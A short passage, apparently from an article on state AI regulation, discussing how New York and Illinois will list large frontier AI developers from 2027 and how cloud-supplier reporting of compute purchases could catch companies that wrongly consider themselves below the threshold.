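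Outsiders can't check the count of large developers precisely, because most leading developers no longer publish how much computing power they use. A better count should be available in 2027, when New York and Illinois must start publishing lists of the large developers that have filed ownership statements. If a list has eight names, the worry about startups will look exaggerated. However, the list would omit any company that wrongly decided it was below the threshold. The state could find some of those companies by requiring cloud suppliers to report any customer that bought enough computing power to train a frontier model.
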